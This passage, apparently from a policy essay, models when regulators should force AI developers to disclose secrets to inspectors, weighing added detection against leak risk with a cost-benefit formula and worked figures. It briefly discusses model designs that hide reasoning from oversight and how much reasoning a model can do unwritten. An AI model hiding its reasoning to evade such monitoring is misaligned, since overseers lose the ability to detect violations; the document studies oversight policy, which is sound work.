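If the law instead banned designs that hide a model's reasoning, disclosing the full recipe might raise the probability of detection by 0.3 rather than 0.01, and the break-even harm would fall from $40 billion to about $1.3 billion. A short confidential answer about how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down would probably provide most of that benefit at much less risk.

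### When a leak causes the same harm elsewhere

A developer's loss from a leak differs from society's. If a domestic rival copies a cheaper training method, some of what the developer loses goes to the rival and its customers. A regulator that counts the developer's whole loss may therefore overstate the harm from disclosure.

An estimate of the loss from a leak will be too low if it ignores what the recipient does with the secret. Suppose inspectors read transcripts that show how a developer organises thousands of research agents, and the transcripts leak to a company in a country with no limits on AI-automated AI research. That company could then do the research the law was meant to prevent, with nobody checking it. The estimate should include this harm, even though it doesn't fall on the original developer.

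Let s be the chance that a leak causes a harm elsewhere as large as the one disclosure is meant to avert. The rule becomes

added detection × chance of a violation × harm > added leak risk × (developer's loss + s × harm)

With the first set of values, an s of 0.1 raises the break-even harm from 2.7 to 3.6 times the developer's loss. If s reaches 0.375, disclosure fails the test however large the harm is, because a larger harm raises both sides of the comparison. So the possibility of a catastrophic violation isn't enough to justify access.

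An s that high seems unlikely for most records. A list of approval times would hardly help anyone automate research. Even useful transcripts might only give the other company something it would have worked out within months. The risk is greater for a method that few others are close to finding, and it would be reasonable to let only a few inspectors read about it, without taking copies. If that reduced the added leak risk from 0.04 to 0.01, disclosure could pass the test for a large enough harm even if every leak caused the same harm elsewhere.
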